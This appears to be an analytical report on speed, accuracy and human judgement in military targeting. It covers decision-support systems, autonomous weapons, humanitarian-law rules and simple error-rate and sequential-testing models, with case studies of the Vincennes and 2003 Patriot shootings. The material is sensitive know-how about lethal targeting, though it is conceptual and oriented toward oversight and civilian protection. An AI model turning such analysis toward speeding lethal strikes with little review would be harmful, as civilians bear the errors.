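# Speed, accuracy and human judgement in autonomous targeting

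## How is a target chosen, and where do machines take part?

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, attacking it, and finding out what the attack achieved. Intelligence analysts, operators, lawyers and commanders share this work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces their use of decision-support software back to the 1970s. Weapons that pick their own targets have also existed for decades. Newer programs learn patterns from large sets of examples, so they can search more drone video, intercepted calls and location records than any staff of analysts could.

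A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Neither has to contain artificial intelligence. Some classifications even count landmines as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

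### One vehicle through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the process of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Doctrines divide it differently. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine manual *Targeting* has six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into four: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. They add that in practice the phases overlap and sometimes run backwards.

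How a target is chosen depends largely on how much time there is. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan. Intelligence specialists vet the evidence behind it, the staff validate it by checking whether it still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and a commander approves the list that includes it. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

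In an invented example, someone fires rockets from an orchard, and ten minutes later a drone films a covered pickup truck on the road leading away. The truck may carry the rocket team, or it may belong to a farmer who has decided to leave.

Before the truck appears, a commander has already made stopping the rocket fire an objective, and the staff have decided what kinds of vehicle count as part of the threat. Blanchard and Bruun regard using AI to set such goals as more of an aspiration than a practice for now.

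To *find* the truck, an analyst has to decide that it deserves attention. Software can detect vehicles in the video and compare their positions with the launch site. Palantir, an American data company, claims that its MetaConstellation platform can also send an alert whenever user-defined conditions are met. The alert already shapes the decision, because the analyst looks at the vehicles that the software has highlighted and probably not at the others.

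To *fix* the truck, the staff must establish where and what it is. Italy's reservation, printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), placed the positive identification of a dynamic target at this step. A person decides whether this is the vehicle from the orchard and whether the people inside are fighters. Software can match the truck against earlier images, or translate and summarise intercepted radio traffic. Some systems also score people. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender combines phone records, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, while a companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military maintains that human analysts identify targets and that authorised officers approve them.

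*Tracking* means following the truck until everyone else is ready. A person decides which cameras to divert to it, and whether the truck that comes out from under a bridge is the same one that went in. Software can follow an object from one video frame to the next, or follow a phone. Another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts its operators when a person they have already chosen reaches a given location.

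In the step that doctrine calls *target*, someone approves or refuses the strike. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (November 2021 edition), calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement. The staff also estimate collateral damage, the casualties and destruction that the strike might inadvertently cause. Software can map what stands near the road, produce a first estimate and suggest a weapon, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. The commander still has to decide whether to attack this particular truck, given where it is and who is near it.

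An operator *engages* a target by releasing the weapon, and can still call off some weapons after release. Onboard software may take over part of the flight. For example, the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that guides a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. This is guidance if the pilot has already picked the target, but the drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the software can choose a different target once the link is lost.

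In the last step, *assess*, people work out what they hit and whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. Someone also has to check whether the truck was what they thought it was, because otherwise a mistake stays in the records as a successful strike.

If the men in the truck opened fire on a passing patrol, the soldiers would not have time even for dynamic targeting. They would respond in what NATO calls a combat engagement, or in self-defence.

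### Three arrangements of human and machine

Militaries can arrange the final decision in three ways. A decision-support system proposes a truck as a target, and a person must approve the strike. A supervised weapon attacks the truck unless a person watching stops it. An unsupervised weapon attacks with no one able to intervene, perhaps because it is out of radio contact or the engagement is over before anyone could react. Supervised and unsupervised weapons are both autonomous weapon systems, since neither needs human input to attack once activated.

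People often describe these arrangements as human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Outlook India (2026) cautions that these labels are not universally agreed legal classifications, and the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between "on" and "out of" as one of degree. It puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, both of which shoot down incoming weapons, out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. If the test were whether the system has an off switch, both would be on the loop.

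A single weapon can also move between arrangements. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage them, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages them without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest sorting systems by how people configure and use them rather than by what they are.

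Operators and software can divide the choice of a target in different ways. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarises, human operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The account is based on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. With Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, by contrast, the defence ministry says an operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the order to engage, after which the drone can complete the interception itself.

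In Blanchard and Bruun's comparison, autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase of the cycle, where they carry out targeting decisions that people made earlier and in general terms ("vehicles of this type, in this area, for the next hour"). Decision-support systems can work in every phase, and they inform a decision about a particular target. If the software mistakes the farmer's truck for the rocket team's, an autonomous weapon will attack the farmer unless something prevents it, whereas with a decision-support system the farmer dies only if a person accepts the proposal and acts on it.

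The timing of the legal judgement also differs. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether the attack is lawful before switching the weapon on, and that judgement is more likely to become outdated the longer the weapon operates or the busier the area is. With a decision-support system, a person can judge at the moment of approval, but may rely too heavily on what the software has supplied.

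The term "human in the loop" establishes only that a person had to act before the weapon fired, not how much thought went into the act. Two officers, both in the loop, might each approve the strike on the truck. One watches the recording of the launch, asks for a second camera angle and takes eight minutes. The other sees a red box around the truck, a score of 0.91 and a queue of thirty more proposals, and takes fifteen seconds. Blanchard and Bruun call a weapon "de facto" autonomous when its operator passively approves whatever the system recommends. They attribute this passivity to speed and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, raises the same concern, that judgement at high pace becomes "procedural rather than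 genuinely reflective". How often this happens is an empirical question that the labels cannot settle.

### The rules that every strike has to meet

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Its central principles still bind these states. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, for instance, find that proportionality is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

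*Distinction* is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the parties to "at all times distinguish" between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A pickup with a launcher under its cover meets this test, but probably no longer does once it has been unloaded and returned to its owner. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian,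 Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools.

*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, regardless of the outcome. Some civilian deaths can therefore be lawful, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

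*Precautions* are the steps that Article 57 requires of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

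The duty to cancel an attack is harder to carry out in some of the three arrangements than in others. An officer considering a proposal can refuse it if a school bus pulls up behind the truck. The supervisor of an automatic weapon can stop it if there is time. If the weapon is unsupervised, nobody can intervene, so the bus's safety depends on whether the designers gave the weapon a way to detect it or the user confined the weapon to a place where no bus would come. Governments' policies on human control are largely attempts to deal with this problem.

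### Counting errors

Verification can wrongly identify a person or object as a lawful target (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). As a hypothetical example, suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles in a district, 20 of which carry rocket teams.

| | Software marks it as a target | Software does not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a rocket team | 16 | 4 | 20 |
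| Does not carry one | 24 (false positives) | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The four unmarked rocket trucks are the false negatives. Precision is the share of those a system marks as targets that really are targets, here 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. The software has still labelled 972 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97 per cent. The two figures differ because real targets are rare (their share of all the vehicles is the base rate). Precision is the figure that matters for the people in the marked vehicles, because a force that struck all 40 would hit 24 with no rocket team in them.

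Staff can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they require a higher score before the software marks a vehicle, it will normally mark fewer than 24 vehicles wrongly but miss more than 4 rocket trucks, so fewer farmers die and more rocket teams escape to fire again. Precision can't determine which balance is right, and it doesn't account for proportionality. A strike on one of the 16 correctly marked trucks is still unlawful if the truck is in a crowd and the expected deaths are excessive.

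### What a person might add

People who want a human in the targeting cycle may want that person to do quite different things. One is to check facts, as when an analyst looks at the video again and sees that the tubes under the cover are irrigation pipes. Such questions have right answers, so counts like those in the table can show whether people, machines or the two together get more of them right.

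Another is the weighing of values. If the identification is certain but the truck has stopped beside a queue outside a bakery, everyone may agree about the number of people in the queue, the blast radius and the damage the rocket team will do if it escapes, and still disagree about whether the strike would be excessive. Experts disagree about what "excessive" means. When Wright asked a panel at a course for US Army lawyers in April 2007 whether there was any consensus, the answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

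The last is mercy towards someone who may lawfully be killed. The law already requires soldiers to spare some enemy fighters. Article 40 of the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight: a person in the enemy's power, one who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or one whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A member of the rocket team who walks away from the truck, alone and unarmed, to wash in a river does not have this protection, because he has not surrendered and is not hurt. If the identification is correct and no civilian is near, a soldier may lawfully kill him. The soldier might also decide to let him finish washing, which would count as a miss in a tally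 of targets hit and missed.

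## When does deciding faster make a targeting decision less accurate?

Deciding faster makes a strike less accurate if the extra time would have brought in useful evidence, and more accurate if the evidence would have gone out of date in the meantime. The officer who spent eight minutes on the truck saw more evidence than the one who spent fifteen seconds, but in those eight minutes the truck might have dropped off its crew or driven into a market. A simple model, in which all the numbers, trucks and buildings are hypothetical, shows how these effects compare.

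### How many looks are enough?

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, originally to test anti-aircraft gunnery efficiently. An observer takes in one piece of evidence at a time and, after each piece, either accepts one of two explanations or keeps looking (Zhang, Mei and Cummings, 2022, *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians*).

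For the truck, the explanations are "rocket team" and "farmer". Each look at the video gives a sign, such as a long bulge under the cover, that is more common on one kind of truck than on the other. The observer divides the probability of that sign on a rocket truck by its probability on a farm truck, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total, so signs of rockets raise the total and signs of farming lower it. The observer stops looking and chooses "rocket team" if the total reaches an upper limit, or "farmer" if it reaches a lower one. Setting the limits further apart reduces errors but requires more looks.

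Let *e* be the chance of error, the same for both kinds of truck, and let *D* be the average amount by which a look moves the total in the right direction. To get an error rate of *e*, the observer sets the limits at plus and minus ln((1 − *e*)/*e*). The total ends at the right limit with probability 1 − *e* and at the wrong one with probability *e*, so on average it travels (1 − 2*e*) times that distance. Dividing by the progress per look gives

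looks needed ≈ (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) ÷ *D*

When *D* is 0.1, a look points to the right answer about 61 per cent of the time. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of the district where 20 of 1,000 vehicles carry rocket teams.

| Error rate *e* | Looks if *D* = 0.1 | Looks if *D* = 0.2 | Share of marked vehicles that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 9 | 84% |
| 1% | 45 | 23 | 33% |
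| 0.1% | 69 | 34 | 5% |

Each tenfold cut in errors requires roughly another 25 looks when *D* is 0.1. Because the base rate is so low, even an observer with a 1 per cent error rate marks about 10 farm trucks along with the 20 rocket trucks.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer looks on average, whichever explanation is true. A person or program that already uses the evidence as well as possible can therefore decide faster only by accepting more errors or finding better evidence.

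The formula is approximate because the total usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. If each yes-or-no look is right 61 per cent of the time, an observer aiming for a 1 per cent error rate has to wait until one answer is 11 ahead of the other. That takes about 49 looks and gives an error rate of 0.7 per cent.

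A bigger problem arises when neither explanation fits. A farm truck full of irrigation pipes might show signs of rockets in half the looks. The observer would need 121 looks on average to reach a limit, and half the time that limit would be the wrong one. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) shows that a sequential test can take longer than a test with a fixed number of looks if reality differs enough from the assumed explanations. The observer would do better to add "pipes" to the list of explanations than to keep counting bulges.

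### When every look rests on the same record

The formula assumes that each look provides independent evidence. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, and 5 per cent of such entries are wrong. One analyst copies the entry into a map, another cites the map in a report, and software proposes the building as a target because of the report. Eventually ten documents list the building as a barracks, all on the basis of the original entry.

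An officer who started from even odds and treated the ten documents as independent, each favouring "barracks" by 19 to 1, would multiply the odds and get about six trillion to one. The true odds are still 19 to 1, because whenever the entry is wrong, all ten documents are wrong too. Reading them for a week would not reduce the 5 per cent chance of error, but a recent photograph of children in the yard might settle in seconds whether the building is a barracks. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may have involved this kind of error. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* tentatively attributes the strike to faulty historical data.

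### What delay costs

Waiting also adds a risk of error, because people move. Suppose the chance that the staff have misidentified the target after *t* minutes of checking is 0.3 × exp(−*t*/5), which starts at 30 per cent and falls to 11 per cent after five minutes. Suppose also that the chance that the scene has changed since checking began is 1 − exp(−*ht*), where *h* is roughly the chance of a change in any one minute. This might be 0.02 for a moving truck and 0.002 for a fixed building.

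| Minutes of checking | Misidentified | Truck: scene changed | Truck: total | Building: scene changed | Building: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 3.9% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| 6 | 9.0% | 11.3% | 20.3% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 17 | 1.0% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 45.2% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

One more minute of checking makes the decision more accurate as long as it removes more misidentification than it adds in staleness. The two are equal at *t* = ln(0.06/*h*) ÷ (0.2 − *h*), which is about 6 minutes for the truck and 17 for the building. An officer who spent 17 minutes checking the truck would be about as likely to hit the wrong thing as one who fired at once. If *h* were 0.06 or more, as it might be for air defence against an incoming missile, extra checking would never improve accuracy in this model.

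Adding the percentages slightly overstates the total chance of error, since both errors can happen in the same strike. Even at six minutes, the best moment to strike the truck, the chance of error is about 20 per cent. That may be too high, and the staff may have to let the truck go.

The staff can also guard against out-of-date information by having someone take a last look just before weapon release, which takes seconds and lets them spend longer on the earlier checks. If that look catches four out of five changes, the best checking time for the truck rises to about 15 minutes and the total error falls to about 7 per cent.

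### How sure should the attacker be?

Let *p* be the probability that the truck carries a rocket team. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong strike and *M* the cost of missing a real target, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Striking is the cheaper choice only when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

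If striking a wrong target is as bad as failing to strike a valid one, the attacker should fire at anything more than 50 per cent likely to be a valid target. If a wrong strike is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent.

How long the staff must look depends on both the required confidence and the base rate. An observer who starts from even odds reaches 99 per cent confidence when Wald's running total gets to about 4.6. If only 20 vehicles in 1,000 carry rocket teams, the total has to reach about 8.5, because the observer starts with odds of 49 to 1 against. If *D* is 0.1, reaching 8.5 takes about 85 looks at a real rocket truck, compared with about 46 from even odds.

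The formula can't supply the values of *M* and *W*. A commander who expects the rocket team to kill a hundred people tonight may set *M* far above *W* and get a threshold of 20 per cent. But a force that struck people at 20 per cent confidence would hardly be treating doubtful cases as civilians, as Article 50 requires. *M* and *W* also leave out the option of waiting. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* sets out a version of the problem in which each look carries a penalty, as errors do. If the penalty for a look is a thousandth of the penalty for an error of either kind, and *D* is 0.1, it is worth looking until the error rate falls to about 1 per cent.

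### Better systems and hurried ones

A force can halve its decision time with or without making more errors, so decision time alone does not show whether accuracy has fallen. Suppose the force starts with 45 looks per truck and an error rate of 1 per cent. If it buys a sharper camera that doubles *D*, it can keep that error rate with 23 looks. If it keeps the old camera and tells its observers to stop after about half as many looks on average, they have to bring the limits closer together, and the error rate rises to about 7 per cent.

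The force with the better camera could also keep taking 45 looks, which would cut its error rate to about 0.01 per cent. With the penalty per look used above, the best compromise would be about 26 looks and an error rate near 0.5 per cent, so the decisions would be both faster and more accurate. Whether faster targeting is less accurate therefore depends on whether the force gains speed by getting more evidence per minute or by settling for less evidence.

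### What happens to people under time pressure

Psychologists have measured this trade-off in a laboratory version of the decision to shoot. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, analysed four experiments with American university students, all of whom described themselves as Caucasian. A man appeared on a screen holding either a handgun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet. The participant had less than a second to press "Shoot" or "Don't Shoot".

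Participants gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. Under these rules, shooting has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a gun is above one third, so the scoring encouraged shooting.

Pleskac and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model to the choices and response times. In this model, much as in Wald's test, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits. The model gives separate estimates of the distance between the limits (the threshold) and the average strength of the evidence at each moment, which corresponds to *D*.

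| Deadline (milliseconds) | Participants | Trials per participant | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 56 | 100 | 1.36 |
| 750 | 38 | 320 | 1.10 |
| 630 | 116 | 80 | 1.04 |
| 630 | 108 | 320 | 0.99 |

People with less time decided on less evidence. In the experiment with a 750-millisecond deadline, they shot unarmed men in 10 to 12 per cent of trials, depending on the man's race. In the larger of the experiments with a 630-millisecond deadline, they did so in 28 to 31 per cent. The experiments used different participants and differed in other ways (the 750-millisecond one blurred half of the objects), so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

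When they pooled the experiments, Pleskac and colleagues found that people with shorter deadlines also took in weaker evidence at each moment. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023), in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, found instead that hurried participants lowered the threshold too, but processed information at the same rate as before. The disagreement matters because the formula for the number of looks holds *D* constant. If hurry also lowers *D*, halving the time reduces accuracy more than the formula predicts. Biggs and colleagues varied the time pressure within a single experiment, so their comparison is cleaner, but the pressure may also have been milder.

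In their second experiment, participants confidently judged how threatening an image was after seeing it for only 30 milliseconds, and longer exposure made little difference to their ratings. A reviewer who has had too little time may therefore feel no less certain, and so may not know to hold back.

In a follow-up in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac changed the scoring for 102 students. One set of points made shooting worthwhile when the chance of a gun was above one-sixth, and the other made it worthwhile only when the chance was above five-sixths. With the lower threshold, students shot 38.7 per cent of unarmed men and failed to shoot 18.8 per cent of armed ones. With the higher threshold, the figures were 20.6 and 40.2 per cent. The scoring changed which kind of error students tended to make, but the total number of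 errors was almost the same.

Johnson and colleagues also tested how incorrect information affects the way people judge later evidence. Before half of the trials, a message told 102 students and 51 police officers that the suspect was armed, and they knew that such messages were usually but not always right. Participants made errors in 15.9 per cent of trials when the message was true and 20.2 per cent when it was false. According to the fitted model, the false message weakened the evidence that people drew from seeing a harmless object. So a person who has already read an incorrect file on a target does not judge a new image fully independently of that file.

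In the same experiment, the officers were more accurate than the students mainly because they picked up stronger evidence in each moment. They made errors in 15.1 per cent of trials, compared with 21.2 per cent for the students. They also took 53 milliseconds longer, but in the model most of that difference came from things other than deliberation, probably slower hand movements, since the officers were older. Eye-tracking research suggests one way people pick up stronger evidence. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of such research, describes elite officers who shifted their gaze to the object in the suspect's hand when they correctly shot an armed suspect, with fixations there rising from 18 to 71 per cent.

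More time does not necessarily remove a bias in the evidence. Pleskac and colleagues found that students treated a man's race as evidence of what he was holding. With the 630-millisecond deadline in the larger experiment, they wrongly shot 31 per cent of unarmed Black men and 28 per cent of unarmed white men. With 850 milliseconds, they no longer shot unarmed Black men at a higher rate than unarmed white men, but they took longer to decide not to shoot them. Extra time can overcome such a bias if the evidence still favours the correct decision on average, but it would not help with a wrong database entry, because every look at the entry would favour the wrong decision.

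These participants all reacted to a still photograph in under a second. Targeting staff work in teams, often for minutes or hours, and can ask for another source. The experiments are good evidence that people under time pressure lower their standard of evidence, but we can infer little from them about how often a targeting headquarters makes errors.

### More checking or more strikes

A staff that saves time with software can use it to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong thing, 50 strikes produce 1 expected error and 1,000 produce 20. At half that error rate, 1,000 strikes still produce 10. To keep the expected number at 1, the force would have to reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent. In Wald's model with *D* at 0.1, that requires 69 looks per target instead of 37. The force would therefore need nearly 40 times as many looks to make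 20 times as many strikes.

Targeting systems that are more accurate per strike can still make more mistakes in total if they make enough extra strikes possible. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes American and Israeli systems as far better than their predecessors at finding targets and at limiting civilian casualties per strike. Even if this is right, the number of people killed also depends on the number of strikes. The extra strikes might still save lives overall if they shortened the war or replaced cruder attacks. An error rate can't show whether they would, because that depends on what the force would otherwise have done.

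Reports of how armed forces have used the time saved mostly describe them producing more targets. Tech Brew cites a former chief of staff of the Israeli military as saying that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that 20 American soldiers using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, handled as much work as 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The new goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. None of these figures includes an error rate, so we can't tell from them whether the systems were better, the decisions were rushed, or both.

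Staff could use the time a machine saves to scrutinise its recommendations. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, proposes using AI to argue against each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while staff consider it. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved.

### Did reviewers in the Iran war have 86 seconds?

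The same commentary uses a widely cited figure of 1,000 American strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran to calculate that there were roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is the average gap between strikes. It is the time available for each decision only if a single team handles every target in turn and nobody has done any work beforehand.

If each target needs 30 minutes of review, 1,000 targets need 500 hours. Twenty-one teams working around the clock could finish that in a day. With eight-hour shifts, the force would need 63 teams, which is a lot, but a large military command might be able to supply them. The bottleneck would be any step that only one person may perform. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes in a day, that commander, working without sleep, would have 86 seconds for each.

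The pace on the first day was also not the pace of the whole campaign. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reports 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days. That is 500 a day, or one every 173 seconds, a rate at which 11 teams working in parallel could spend half an hour on each strike. It is also unclear what counts as one decision. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimated that Israel hit around 2,000 targets in the first four days, while the Israeli military reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs over roughly the same period. Dividing the time by the number of bombs gives a much shorter time per decision than dividing it by the number of targets.

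Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision. Neither statement shows how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent, and RUSI calls the degree of human oversight unclear.

Much of the work may also have come before the war. Rudaw quotes Palantir's chief technology officer as saying that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to target 1,000 sites in Iraq in 2003, or about 9 to 18 analyst-days per site. He has an interest in making the old method sound slow, but the number of bombs dropped on the first night would not show that those analysts had been rushed. Another RUSI commentary argues that commanders should move human judgement to the period before an operation, when people have full information and no time pressure.

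For fixed targets this is a good answer to the 86-second calculation, but early preparation again creates a delay in which information can go out of date. Suppose that one building in a hundred changes its use each month. On a list of 1,000 buildings that analysts checked perfectly a year ago, about 114 would now have a different use. To find them, someone would have to check all 1,000 again shortly before the strikes.

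## What has happened when weapons had only seconds to choose?

Staff cannot check an incoming missile months ahead, as they can a list of buildings. The case for letting a weapon decide is strongest in air defence and for jammed drones, because a person may be too slow to stop a missile and a pilot cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link. Investigators have reconstructed several air-defence disasters almost second by second. The evidence on drones is thinner, and most of it comes from people who build, buy or fly them, or have been attacked by them.

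### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used Aegis's recordings to compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew reported.

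The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and one of their two guns had jammed. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard about the aircraft roughly four minutes before he decided, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was within ten miles.

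The first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Warships use identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that sends a signal to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used and reported the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner had sent only its civilian code. The operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow an aircraft, and he had probably left it set to the area around the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried in the signal of a military plane on the ground. The ship never received the military code again, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

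The second was about height. In the last minute or so, a sailor called out repeatedly, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His console would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain without checking his own console, which also showed a climb. The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude in real time. The airliner was still climbing and inside its assigned airway when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

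Aegis's data were correct, but the crew misread them. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure what is happening may reject or distort information that does not fit. More time did not help here. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off because he had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm an attack. During the two minutes or so that this gained him, he received a false report that the aircraft was diving.

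Of his superiors, Crist thought that report might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. Some evidence suggests that a calmer crew would have decided differently. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the frigate USS Sides, also tracking the aircraft, judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. But the Sides was about 18 miles away and not in a gun battle.

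A program deciding from Aegis's own data would not have mistaken the airliner's climb for a dive, but whether it would have spared the airliner depends on its rule for firing. Crowe listed the evidence against the aircraft: it came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship, kept getting closer and answered no warnings. All of that was true, and a program that treated it as sufficient grounds to fire would have shot the airliner down. A program could instead spare any aircraft that climbs inside an airway and sends a civilian code, but Crowe objected that an attacker could use an airway and a civilian code as a disguise.

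### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot's main task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Its software classifies whatever its radar detects, and during the invasion crews believed classifications that were wrong.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no reply and fired in line with their rules for self-defence, killing both airmen.

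The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the crew.

The defence minister, Ivor Caplin, told Parliament that no single cause explained the shooting (Caplin, 2004). The Tornado's IFF had failed, though FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it appeared to the crew to be working. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, according to a passage from the board's findings copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, and a jet coming in to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat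 known to exist in Iraq.

The battery was also cut off from other units because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, according to a second FlightGlobal article. The military calls this "autonomous mode", but people still decided to fire. In this report's terms, the Patriot was acting as a decision-support system when it killed the Tornado's crew.

In April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Similar false classifications happened at other times. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, who described screens showing incoming missiles that were really friendly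 aircraft or did not exist.

Yet the Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

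Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements were wrongful, a share of 18 per cent that a report from the US Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. The precision of the Patriot and its crews together was therefore about 82 per cent, even though there were only two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Precision was much lower than the second figure might suggest because real targets were rare too.

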